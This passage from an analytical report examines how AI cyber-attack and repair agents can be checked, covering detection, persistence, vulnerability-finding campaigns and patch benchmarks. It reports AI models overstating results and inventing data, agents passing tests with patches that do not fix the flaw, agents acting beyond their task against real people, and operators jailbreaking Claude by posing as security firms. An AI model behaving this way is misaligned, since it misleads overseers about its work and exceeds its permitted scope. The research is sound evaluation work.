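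Another substitute is a live opponent. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers mostly from two companies in the field, puts AI defenders into simulated networks. The attacker's score is the number of flags it captures or machines it takes over, so noisy activity lowers the score only if the defender reacts to it. On a network of 30 machines, the attacker captured 20 of 30 flags without an opponent and none when AI defenders protected every machine. This result is weak evidence about stealth, because the defenders had blocked connections so broadly that nobody could reach the servers. In another scenario, a small defender model detected the attacker ten times faster than a larger model did, yet the attacker still took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. A score based on captured machines therefore doesn't measure stealth,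 since an attacker can fail without being noticed or succeed despite being noticed.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, scores evasion separately. Its report *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that overall cyber capability rose sharply, while the evasion score rose only from 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 52% for GPT-6 Astra. This is consistent with models improving fastest where checks are clear, but one pair of scores is weak evidence, and the scores also depend on the detectors used in the test.

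A more modest check would test whether an attack evades a specific set of detectors. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026), a study of AI agents that simulate attackers, leaves measuring detectability to future work but notes that its recorded runs already contain traces that common security products look for. Researchers could feed such records to a chosen set of products and count the alarms. A program can verify in minutes that these products raised no alarm, but this would not show that the attack evades every possible detector.

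An attacker can't prove that it has gone unnoticed, just as, in Herley's argument, no observation can certify a system as secure. One detection shows that it was noticed, but a month with no visible response could mean that defenders are watching and waiting. The attacker may find out late, or never, whether it was noticed.

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its Claude model to break into organizations, according to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic believes the group was sponsored by the Chinese state. Over the next ten days, the company mapped the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. An operator whose account still worked during that time could have believed the operation was secret, even though Anthropic had already detected it. In this case the model's provider detected the attack, and a simulated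 victim network does not include a model provider.

### Keeping access over time

To check persistence, a program would have to test weeks or months later whether the attacker can still get in after restarts, password changes and clean-ups. Tests are much shorter. Some sessions run by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues lasted 60 minutes, and their longest scenarios are meant for 4 to 24 hours. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours. The wait would be even less practical in training. Xiaomi's engineers check about 1,000 cyber attempts in each training step, so with a one-month persistence test they would have to keep that many simulated networks running for a month before they could update the model once.

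A short test is also a poor predictor of how well an agent can avoid detection over a long period. Suppose defenders have a 1% chance of finding agent A on any given day and a 5% chance of finding agent B.

| Agent | Still inside after 1 day | After 30 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (1% a day) | 99% | 74% | 40% |
| B (5% a day) | 95% | 21% | 1% |

After 90 days, A is about 40 times as likely as B to have survived, but in a one-day test they look almost the same. Researchers would need nearly 300 one-day runs of each agent to distinguish them reliably. Even then, the 90-day projection assumes that the daily risk stays constant, but real defenders search harder after a tip or an incident elsewhere.

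A designer can script a month of restarts, updates and password changes into an hour and then test whether the attacker still has access. This covers the events the designer thought of, but not an administrator who becomes curious about an unfamiliar account. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on AI defenders, uses a score that reflects when the defender contained the attacker, because the final state of the network looks the same whether the defender acted at once or after ten minutes. A range could also score an attacker by how long it stays, though over minutes rather than months.

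The 2025 campaign offers little evidence on how well a model maintains access on its own, because Anthropic found signs that the group handed its access to other teams for the longer operations.

### Working on systems never seen before

An attacker wants to know how often an attack will work on machines it hasn't been tested on, and whether a failed attempt would alert the owner. A check would have to measure results on the systems the attacker will face, but a test designer can only include systems that are available to copy.

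Repeating a test on one network does not show how many other networks a model could break into. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. If the runs are independent, the model's true success rate on that network is probably above 78%, since a model with a 78% rate would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time. But the sample size for estimating the share of all networks that the model could break into is one, and the same calculation puts the lower limit at 5%. Even that limit assumes that AISI picked the network at random, whereas AISI built it, and a misconfiguration gave the models more access at the start than the designers intended.

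The usual substitute is to hold back some machines from training, as Normann and colleagues did, but these tend to resemble the training machines because the same people build both. On public practice networks, an agent may also find published solutions online. This happened in one run by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, so they accepted only 14 of the agent's 19 flags.

Testers can also use real systems with the owner's permission, as AISI did with its own platform. The models found flaws there that nobody had planted, including a route that took five steps. For software, Heelan urges AI companies to run their agents against current, well-defended programs such as Firefox and the Linux kernel, and to publish how much computing they used and how many exploits they got, even if they got none. A result of zero would still be informative because the amount of computing would show how hard the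 agents had tried.

### Deceiving people

Many intrusions begin when someone opens an attachment or gives away a password. The immediate result is easy to check, and companies already send their staff simulated phishing emails and count who clicks. It takes longer to find out whether the person later becomes suspicious and reports the message.

Heelan's first condition is the main one that fails here. The agent has no environment where it can make thousands of attempts, because each attempt needs a person who doesn't know about the test, and people become warier once they have been fooled. Practicing on the public is unacceptable. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after agents went beyond their task and acted against real people, and that it tightened internet access before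 resuming.

Designers can instead have a language model play the employee. This makes attempts cheap, but the agent learns what fools a language model. The operators of the 2025 campaign deceived Claude by claiming to work for legitimate security firms, but that doesn't show that the same story would have fooled a person at one of the victim organizations.

### Choosing a target worth attacking

Checking whether an agent chose a good target would require measuring what the attack was worth to the attacker, minus its cost and the risk of retaliation. The value of a stolen document may become clear only years later. In a cyber range, the designer chooses the target, so the agent does not make this decision. Lohn lists attackers' freedom to choose whom to strike, when, and with what goal as one of the arguments that offense has an advantage. Tests with a fixed target therefore omit part of what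 is supposed to favor attackers.

Where it applies, the amount of money taken is the best substitute measure of an attack's success. The smart contract tests described earlier can count what the agent took because the blockchain records it. Espionage has no comparable unit for the value of stolen information. In the 2025 campaign, human operators chose the roughly 30 targets. Claude sorted the stolen data by intelligence value, and people reviewed its recommendations before approving what to take.

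An agent's own ratings of its finds seem unreliable, judging by AISI's test of its own platform. Models produced more reports rated "high" or "critical" by reviewing source code than by any other method, but an experienced engineer found that many of the problems were less serious than claimed or impossible to exploit, and that some were deliberate design choices. Source code review was the easiest method to set up but took the most human time, because only the most experienced engineers could pick out the important reports.

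### When the model overstated its results

The 2025 campaign also shows that an attacking model's reports of its own success can be unreliable. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but also says Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have obtained login credentials that didn't work and presented public information as critical discoveries. The operators had to check its claims carefully, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

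The two kinds of error differ in how easily a program could catch them. Trying a password immediately shows whether it works, although a failed login on a live network may alert the defenders. Discovering that a "secret" is already public requires someone to know what outsiders know and what the attacker's employer would value. The group could check the first stage automatically because Claude tested its exploits by having the target system call back. Later, when the goal was useful intelligence, the group needed people to judge the results.

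In Anthropic's example of an attack on a database, Claude worked for two to six hours and a human operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing its findings and approving what to steal. In a single operation, a person may be able to quickly check a goal that a program can't, but spending the same few minutes on each of the many thousands of attempts in a training run would take a great deal of labor. Anthropic doesn't say how often Claude overstated its results, and it could see only the group's use of its own model.

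## Checking the discovery of unknown vulnerabilities, a task attackers and defenders share

An agent that searches software for unknown vulnerabilities has no known crash to match and no flag to capture, because nobody can say in advance what it ought to find. A program can still check much of what the agent submits, and the check is the same whether the people running the agent want to attack the software or repair it. It has four steps:

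1. The agent submits a PoC, usually with an explanation of the flaw.
2. A program runs the target on the PoC and records whether a fault occurs.
3. A program or a person compares the fault with those already known, to separate new bugs from repeats.
4. Someone rates how much harm the flaw could do.

Programs confirm memory errors reliably. They are less reliable at recognizing repeats, and rating severity still depends mostly on human judgment.

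### Confirming that a fault is real

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models had found more than 500 unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software by March 2026. Anthropic concentrated on memory corruption because it could confirm such flaws fairly easily by watching for crashes and running sanitizers. It then had Claude criticize the crashes, remove duplicates and re-rank the rest. So Anthropic used a repeatable check only to confirm the flaws, and relied on a language model to sort them.

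A confirmed fault isn't necessarily a vulnerability. In autumn 2026 the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program with more than 20 billion installations, enrolled it in OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for finding flaws in open-source projects. Anthropic's first message listed 45 vulnerabilities, with files for reproducing them. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that 41 of the reports described real problems, but the maintainers counted only five of these as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. The other 36 were ordinary bugs. Three more reports described things that were not bugs at all, and the remaining one had the logic backwards, so its suggested change would have introduced the flaw it described.

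Stenberg also describes a trend in AI-assisted reports, in which models construct sequences of calls or combinations of options that make curl misbehave but that no real application is likely to use. A sanitizer doesn't detect whether a real application would use the library that way. A designer can make the check stricter by having the agent supply only input data to a test program written by the maintainers, instead of writing its own program around the library. The agent then gets no credit for flaws in code that the test program never runs.

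### Separating new bugs from repeats

Suppose an agent submits 30 crashing inputs, of which 28 trigger the same bug and the other two each trigger a different bug. If every crash earns a point, 27 of the 30 points go to repeats, and training teaches the agent to produce more inputs that trigger a bug it has already found.

Designers can reduce duplicate counting by comparing stack traces, the lists of function calls in progress when each crash occurred, and treating matching traces as one bug. If the check compares long sections of the traces, it may count one bug several times because different inputs reach it by different routes. If it compares only the top entry, it may merge two bugs that crash the program in the same function.

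The top entry can also be uninformative. Anthropic's (2026) dashboard of the flaws its models find in open-source software lists one in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, as an overflow in a source file that belongs to the sanitizer. Many unrelated bugs could share that location. Xiaomi's rule avoids this problem by taking the topmost entry from the project's own code. Counting is hard for people too. The same FreeRDP finding has two records in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

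A patch gives better evidence of whether two crashes have the same cause, since they probably do if the same small change stops both. But nobody has written a patch for an unknown bug, so the reward would again have to wait until a defender writes one.

Anthropic's own process missed some duplicates, so maintainers received several reports of the same flaw from the company. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the number of findings reported to maintainers fell between the October and November updates, partly because many turned out to duplicate the company's other findings.

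An agent also can't look up what other people have reported privately. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) identifies 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities. An earlier VulnCheck post describes a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that the security firm AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Such rediscoveries do little harm in training, because the agent has shown the same skill as the first finder, but they still take up maintainers' time.

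### Flaws that leave the program running

A program with a logic flaw can run normally while doing something it should not do. For example, one flaw on Anthropic's list is in a function in wolfSSL, a cryptography library. The function finished decrypting a message without verifying its authentication tag, a short code that reveals whether anyone has altered the message. A sanitizer doesn't detect this kind of flaw. A checking program must be given the rule that the function has to reject altered messages, but it can then test the function in a moment.

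Anthropic's dashboard lists about 95 CVE records. By the company's categories, roughly 70 are memory errors or closely related, and about 25 are other flaws, such as missing permission checks and failures to verify a certificate. The list includes only flaws that Anthropic is free to publish, so it doesn't show how often the models find each kind.

Designers have several substitutes for the sanitizer. They can write validators for a particular application, like the rule about altered messages, but each one covers only a single property that someone thought to check. For access control, they can put a random secret in one user's account and check whether an agent with a different account can obtain it. They can also run two libraries that implement the same standard on the same input. A disagreement suggests that at least one is wrong but doesn't show which.

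David and Gervais (2026), in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, built 20 small services, ten web services and ten compiled C programs, each with one planted flaw of a different type. For full credit, an agent had to name the right type and demonstrate the flaw to a checking program that used no language model. Agents named the right type in 58.0% of 600 runs but demonstrated the flaw in only 49.8%. Checking only the type would have rewarded about 16% more runs.

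The agents demonstrated 74.3% of the web flaws and 25.3% of the flaws in C programs. A program checked both kinds, so the C flaws were probably harder to find or demonstrate, and a difference in checking is unlikely to explain the gap. The method is limited for open search because the answer key lists one flaw for each service, so an agent that found a second, accidental flaw would get no credit.

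Without a validator, a vulnerability reported as "confirmed" may still be false. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a May scan of curl with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. The scan reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, none of them memory errors, and the scanning system had confirmed each one by rereading the source code. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one as a vulnerability, of low severity. Three of the others were false positives that described behavior covered in curl's documentation, and one was an ordinary bug. Five findings are too few to give a reliable error rate, but the false positives illustrate why a check for logic flaws has to account for what the program is meant to do.

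### What a false report costs

Someone has to read each false report sent to a maintainer and often try to reproduce the problem. In slides from a talk, Stenberg estimated that 30 to 70% of submissions to curl were AI-written junk, though he noted that the exact rate is hard to assess. According to LWN, a Linux news site, he asked people submitting reports to declare whether they had used AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. He also tried bans and public shaming. The project ended its bug bounty, which paid for valid reports, at the end of January 2026.

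By April the junk had largely disappeared. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reported that submissions were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15 to 16% turned out to be vulnerabilities, about the same share as before AI. In May, Stenberg put the rate at four to five times that of 2024, or more than one report a day (quoted in Willison, 2026). If the share of vulnerabilities was the same in both years, the number of reports that were not vulnerabilities also rose four- or fivefold. At a share of 15 to 16%, the maintainers had to assess six or seven reports for each vulnerability they confirmed.

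More accurate reports did not end the overload. Since October 26, 2026, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that more volunteers can help assess them. Stenberg acknowledges that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit those flaws.

A training reward can include the cost of a false report. Suppose a confirmed vulnerability earns 1 and a rejected report loses *c*. An agent that gives its finding a probability *q* of being real expects *q* − *c*(1 − *q*), so it should submit only if

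q > c / (1 + c).

With no penalty, the agent does best by submitting every guess. With a penalty of *c* = 1, it should submit only findings that are probably real, and with *c* = 4, only those it is at least 80% sure of. The penalty works only if the trainers can tell which reports are false, so it suits memory errors and planted flaws better than an open search for logic flaws.

### Rating severity

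People who hope for a bounty have a reason to exaggerate the severity of what they find, and Stenberg complained in his talk that every report arrived labeled critical. Models also overrate severity. In September, Garrity compared ratings for findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Rewarding an agent according to its own severity ratings would probably make this worse.

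Severity depends on facts outside the code, such as who uses a feature and what else an attacker would need. OSS Scanner also found one of the worst curl flaws in years, a memory error in uploads that could let a malicious server run its own code. The maintainers rated it high rather than critical because an attack would need several unlikely conditions to hold at once, and most attempts would only crash curl. They brought forward the release containing this fix and fixes for 21 less serious vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*).

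The standard can also change. The curl project has raised its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability, which partly explains why it accepted so few of the 45 reports. An agent trained on ratings from before the change would rate some new reports incorrectly.

### The campaigns of 2026

The largest campaign with published counts is Anthropic's. In April it launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic also scanned open-source projects, and its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported the first results in May. Outside security firms reviewed most of the findings that Anthropic had assessed.

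| Findings | Who judged them | Judged | Real | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's open-source scans, rated high or critical by the model, May | Mostly security firms | 1,752 | 1,587 (91%) | 165 |
| Anthropic's open-source scans, all severities, November | Security firms | 6,376 | 6,009 (94%) | 367 |
| Mythos Preview on curl, May | curl maintainers | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| OSS Scanner on curl, November | curl maintainers | 45 | 41 (91%) | 4 |

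"Real" in Anthropic's rows includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the affected code is hard to reach. The 94% is therefore most comparable to the 41 real problems in curl, only five of which the maintainers counted as vulnerabilities. In the May group, reviewers agreed that 1,094 of the 1,752 findings (62.4%) were of high or critical severity.

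By November 2, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate findings, and the firms had reviewed only about one in six. Anthropic prioritized the more severe findings, so the 94% figure may not hold for the rest.

Anthropic had sent maintainers 5,087 findings by then, 3,225 of them directly, without the firms' review and in some cases at the maintainers' request. Maintainers had patched 629, about 12%. In May they had patched 75 of 530 high- or critical-severity findings, or 14%. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low figure at the time: most reports were recent, its own search for patches probably missed some, and maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked it to slow down. New reports kept arriving, so we can't tell from the November share how many older findings remain unpatched.

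Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic withheld the details needed to judge its claims. The details that Anthropic later released didn't settle the matter. Garrity counted 245 withdrawn findings and took them as a reason to doubt the high rate of real findings. That inference is weak, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and publishes them under a new code. Garrity also found 202 fixed findings in Anthropic's public ledger in September, while its dashboard showed 421, a mismatch that is harder to explain.

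Organizations that search their own code process their findings faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one Firefox release while testing Mythos Preview, and companies used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, by Anthropic's count. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies being able to fix their own code without waiting for volunteers.

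The curl project provides a little evidence about OpenAI's tool, Codex Security. Curl's maintainers used it alongside tools from AISLE and ZeroPath, and the three together led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months. Probably a dozen or more of the bugs were vulnerabilities. Stenberg doesn't say how many came from each tool.

### Where attackers and defenders part

Trainers on either side could use the same reward for finding a new, confirmed flaw. But an attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to find the important ones and then repair them.

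The 45 curl reports illustrate the difference in work between attackers and defenders. An attacker who read them in random order would reach the first of the five vulnerabilities after seven or eight reports on average, and could stop there if that flaw were usable, which its low severity makes doubtful. The maintainers had to assess all 45 reports and fix 41 problems, eleven of which were still open when Stenberg wrote about them.

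Attackers also have a simpler way to judge severity, which is to try to build an exploit and run it with the kind of check that Heelan used. Defenders can also learn from a working exploit that a flaw is serious, but if the attempt fails, they still have to decide whether to repair the flaw. Publishing a repair creates more work. Stenberg says that as soon as curl announces a fix, researchers use AI tools to look for similar mistakes and for gaps in the fix.

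### Should defenders train agents to hack?

The February 2026 position paper *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues) argues that attacks by AI agents are inevitable and that safeguards built into models fail against attackers who run their own copies. It therefore recommends that defenders develop agents that can attack, keep them inside audited cyber ranges, and use what they learn to train defensive agents for wider release.

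Zhuo and colleagues base their case for training on a clear reward, writing that cyber ranges suit RL because an exploit either triggers a vulnerability or fails. That holds for flaws a range's designers already understand. But the paper's larger aim is agents that discover unknown vulnerabilities, and for those the reward must also account for repeated findings and severity. The researchers acknowledge part of the difficulty, saying that most labels in vulnerability-detection data are noisy, that agents can exploit faults in a test environment instead of solving the task, and that records of complex real attacks are hard to obtain.

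Their forecast that developers would move from fixed workflows to trained agents has held up well. The best CyberGym result they reported was 28.9%, and Xiaomi's trained models scored far higher on the corrected version of CyberGym later that year.

The inference from better discovery to better defense is weaker. Zhuo and colleagues expect that as agents get better at finding flaws, defenders will be able to patch faster. But Anthropic's open-source campaign soon found flaws faster than people could review and repair them. The argument applies much better to companies that can repair their own code than to volunteer projects.

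Zhuo and colleagues' objection to other safeguards also applies to their containment plan. They say access controls fail once models become widely available, and that even restricted models can leak or be copied. An attack agent confined to a range could leak in the same way. AISI paused its highest-risk tests after agents acted outside their task, which also shows that such agents are hard to contain in practice. The researchers could reply that attackers will build these agents anyway, so a leak would add little. That reply depends on their claim that AI-driven attacks are inevitable, which they support mainly by pointing to how quickly attackers adopted earlier kinds of automation.

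Zhuo and colleagues propose defensive agents that can detect flaws, explain their causes and repair them, but can't attack. However, an agent that can find an unknown flaw and explain its cause can already do much of an attacker's work. To train agents to repair flaws, developers also need a way to tell correct patches from wrong ones, which a successful exploit doesn't provide.

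## Checking a patch with tests, and how wrong patches pass

If trainers have an input that crashes a program, they can start checking a repair agent's patch by applying it and running the input again to see whether the program still crashes. Checking whether the patch is correct is much harder.

In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a survey of automated vulnerability repair, Li, Shezan and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for an effective patch: it must remove the vulnerability, introduce no new bugs or vulnerabilities, and preserve what the program is supposed to do. Professional developers miss these conditions too. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study in which about 12% of security patches were defective: 7% didn't fully remove the flaw and 5% introduced a new one.

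Most automatic checks replay the PoC, run the project's existing tests, or do both. These tests are small programs that the developers wrote to confirm that particular functions give particular results.

| Condition | Replaying the PoC | Running the existing tests |
|---|---|---|
| The vulnerability is gone | Covers one of the many inputs that might trigger it | Rarely covers it, since the tests usually passed while the flaw was there |
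| Nothing new is broken | Covers only the code that this one input reaches | Covers functions that somebody wrote a test for |
| Intended behavior is kept | Doesn't cover it, since a program that rejects every input would pass | Covers the behavior that the developers thought to test |

Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the available tests, whether or not it is correct. They call a plausible but incorrect patch overfitting, because it handles the cases the tests cover but fails on others.

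### From early repair programs to coding agents

Early repair programs such as GenProg searched through variants of a faulty program until one passed the tests. In 2015 Qi and colleagues re-ran patches that such systems had produced. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recounts that some of these patches did not produce the results the tests were meant to require, and others passed but broke functionality. In the setup for the PHP programming language, the patched interpreter helped determine whether it had passed its own tests.

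Smith and colleagues, also in 2015, used one set of tests to guide the repair and a separately written set to judge the result. More thorough tests during repair led to better results on the separate set. Patches by novice programmers also overfitted, so the problem isn't limited to machines. Long and Rinard later examined all the patches that two repair systems could have produced, and found that wrong plausible patches outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Giving a system more variants to search made it find fewer correct repairs when it stopped at an early plausible patch.

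The same problem occurs when language models patch much larger programs. In SWE-bench, a widely used set of tasks, an agent receives a report of a software problem and the project's code, and tests check whether it has resolved the problem. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) introduced PatchDiff, which generates tests on which the agent's patch and the developers' patch behave differently. The researchers applied it to 877 plausible patches from three systems. Running all the available developer tests exposed 68 (8%) as wrong. PatchDiff flagged 260 (30%), including 215 that the developer tests had missed.

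A patch that behaves differently from the developers' patch isn't always wrong, so the researchers judged 77 of the flagged patches by hand. They found 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. If those 77 are typical of the flagged patches, between 11% and 31% of all the plausible patches were wrong, depending on the undecided cases. The range is wide because a differential test can find an input for which nobody stated the intended result. The patches were for ordinary software problems, not vulnerabilities.

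### A patch that silences a crash

Vulnerability repair usually starts with less evidence, often a single PoC and a sanitizer report. SEC-bench, a set of 300 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects, checks a patch by replaying the PoC. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *PATCHBENCH* that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, passed 97.3% of SEC-bench tasks with the model GPT-5.6 Sol. They set out to learn how many of the passing patches were real repairs.

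One of their examples is CVE-2022-1276, a flaw in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby programming language.

1. mruby first compiles a program into simple instructions, and a second component, the virtual machine, then executes them.
2. If a function call has 14 arguments or fewer, the compiler passes them one by one. If it has 15 or more, the compiler has to pack them into a single array.
3. In one kind of assignment, two extra values travel with the ordinary arguments, so the compiler should start packing at 13 ordinary arguments. A later check in the compiler used 14, and the packing didn't happen.
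4. The virtual machine counted 15 values, assumed that they were packed, and treated the first one as the address of an array. It then read memory that it should not have read, and the sanitizer stopped the program.

The developers corrected the condition in the compiler. The agent instead added a check in the virtual machine, at the point of the crash, that the first value is an array. This stopped the PoC from crashing mruby, so the agent passed.

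The agent's patch did not fix the vulnerability in mruby, because other routines in the virtual machine read arguments in the same way, and a similar assignment to part of an array still caused an invalid read. The patch also left mruby computing wrong results without crashing, which is harder to notice than the original fault. If the first argument is an array, it gets past the new check, and the virtual machine unpacks it as though it were the whole list of arguments.

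The sanitizer report mentioned only the virtual machine, which may explain where the agent put its patch. On SEC-bench, 81% of Codex's patches changed a function that appears in the crash's stack trace. Much of this is expected, since the developers also repaired code on the trace in about two-thirds of the tasks. But in 64% of the 92 tasks where the developers had repaired code elsewhere, Codex still changed a function on the trace and passed.

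Shen and colleagues also suspected that models remember old repairs, so they scored how closely each patch resembled the developers' original fix, comparing both the changed code and the structure around it. They counted scores above 0.75 as likely memorization. On average, 25% of the patches from three agents scored above that threshold, against 11% when the same models saw only the vulnerable code and had no tools. The researchers suggest that the extra context helps a model recall the fix. An agent that can compile and test its work may also find the right fix more often, and there may be only one natural way to write a missing bounds check. A remembered patch can be correct, but counting it as a success overstates how well the agent would repair a new flaw.

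### PatchBench

To address both problems, Shen and colleagues built PatchBench, with 213 tasks from 32 projects. They kept only vulnerabilities whose fix lies outside the crash trace. They moved each one into the newest version of its project where it could still be reproduced, and altered the surrounding code so that the historical fix would no longer apply.

Each task also has a reference patch prepared by hand, because some official fixes were wrong. In Skia, a graphics library, a commit listed as the fix for a memory error only changed how the test program interpreted its input. The proof of concept (PoC) stopped working, but the error remained.

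For each task, the researchers spent twenty minutes fuzzing, which means running the program on many automatically altered inputs. Half of that time went on inputs close to the path that the original PoC takes through the program. They sorted the results into inputs that crash the vulnerable version but not the reference version, and harmless inputs that crash neither. A patch had to meet four requirements:

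- None of the crashing inputs triggers a sanitizer error any more.
- None of the harmless inputs triggers a new one.
- On the harmless inputs, the program's output matches that of the reference version.
- The program passes every project test that the reference version passes.

Eleven agents tried all 213 tasks and could replay the original PoC while they worked. These are the results for six of them and the average for all eleven.

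| Agent and model | Original PoC | PoC variants | Behavior checks | All checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis, two models | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
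| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| Average of all eleven | 83.1% | 65.9% | 63.4% | 45.3% |

Checking patches with only the original PoC overstated the average success rate by a factor of 1.83 and ranked the agents incorrectly. OpenHands with GPT-5 ranked fourth on the PoC alone but eighth on all checks. OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash passed far fewer PoCs than with GPT-5 but repaired slightly more vulnerabilities. Money wasn't the main obstacle, since raising the limit from $5 to $25 a task increased the best agent's success rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

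Codex produced 81 patches that passed the PoC but failed the fuller validation. In 41 of them, it added a local guard near the crash, such as a bounds check or an early exit, and left other routes to the same flaw open. Other agents changed what the program does. In assimp, a library for loading 3D models, Claude Code rewrote a loop and prevented the overflow, but the library then returned a model with a different number of faces. In nDPI, which analyzes network traffic, an agent called Buttercup stopped the crash by deleting the block of code that extracts information about encrypted connections, which also removed that feature.

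### How many accepted patches are wrong

The factor of 1.83 can be turned into an error rate. If trainers rewarded every patch that stopped the original PoC, 83.1 of every 100 attempts would earn a reward, and only 45.3 would deserve one. The share of wrong patches among the rewarded ones is

(83.1 − 45.3) / 83.1 = 1 − 1/1.83 ≈ 45%.

The false-accept rate, the share of failed attempts that pass the check, is higher. On average the agents failed 54.7% of the tasks, and in 37.8% of all tasks they failed but still passed the PoC replay, so the rate is 37.8 / 54.7, or 69%. For Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol it is 93%, so replaying the PoC hardly distinguishes its good patches from its bad ones. By comparison, in the CyberGym experiment by Du and colleagues, accepting any crash would have made about one in seven passes doubtful.

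Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which a guard near the crash is likely to be wrong, so their figures probably overstate the error for an ordinary mix of vulnerabilities. Their stricter validation also makes mistakes. When they reviewed the accepted patches by hand, about 7% of those from Codex and from Atlantis still left the cause partly in place. They also examined all 18 Codex patches that failed only the comparison of outputs, and every one was wrong. With only 18 cases, though, the true share of good patches among such rejections could still be as high as about 15%.

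Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, found similar results without selecting for distance from the crash. They collected 112 past bugs from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. Besides the PoC and the existing tests, they ran the tests that developers had added when fixing each bug. Among patches that stopped the PoC, 44% of Claude Sonnet 4.0's, 43% of Sonnet 4.5's and 33% of Opus 4.7's failed the developers' new tests. The existing tests caught little, as the three models passed them in 95 to 97% of cases.

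In one example, PHP's `range()` function, which makes a list of values between two limits, crashed when one limit was a number and the other an array, because the code wrongly treated both as text. The developers fixed how the function identifies types. A more defensive patch could report an error unless both limits are text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's older tests, but the defensive one also rejects a number paired with a number written as text, which PHP is supposed to accept. Only the test that came with the developers' fix detects this error.

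The developers' tests can also reject good patches. Wu and colleagues warn that a test may depend on a detail of the developers' own solution, such as an exact message, that a different valid patch would have no reason to copy. Le and colleagues found a fault in their own procedure. An agent correctly repaired Fiber, a web framework, and then improved one of its test files. The evaluation program could no longer insert the developers' tests into that file, so it recorded a failure. Such conflicts affected up to about 32% of cases in a full run, and the researchers now restore the original test files before scoring.

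### When people inspect the patches

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition in which fully automatic systems had to find and repair vulnerabilities in real open-source software. The organizers planted most of the flaws, so a model could not have memorized their fixes. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on coordinating several repair agents, the organizers checked the submitted patches by hand after the competition.

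In *SoK*, a study of the competition, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) later ran two general repair agents on its 63 vulnerabilities. A patch had to compile, stop the PoC and pass the project's tests. Two experts then judged whether it was correct. They rejected 20 of 53 patches by Claude Code (38%) and 26 of 57 by a simpler agent (46%). In the competition itself, the two leading systems had error rates of 16% and 21%. Shen and colleagues quote the audit as "16% to 38%", but the lower figure is for the competition winner and the higher one is for Claude Code.

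The experts found violations of all three conditions. Some agents stopped an endless loop by capping the number of iterations, without fixing the reason it never ended. A patch to an image library produced the wrong colors along edges. Another patch removed a call that frees memory, which replaced the original flaw with a memory leak.

The model calls for the two agents cost about $120 and $222, while expert review of each agent's patches took a person-week. At that pace, reviewing 1,000 patches, roughly the number of cyber attempts in one of Xiaomi's training steps, would take about 18 person-weeks. Li and colleagues found that 56 of 79 papers on automated vulnerability repair relied at least partly on manual checks. Manual review is feasible for a published evaluation, but hardly for every step of a training run.

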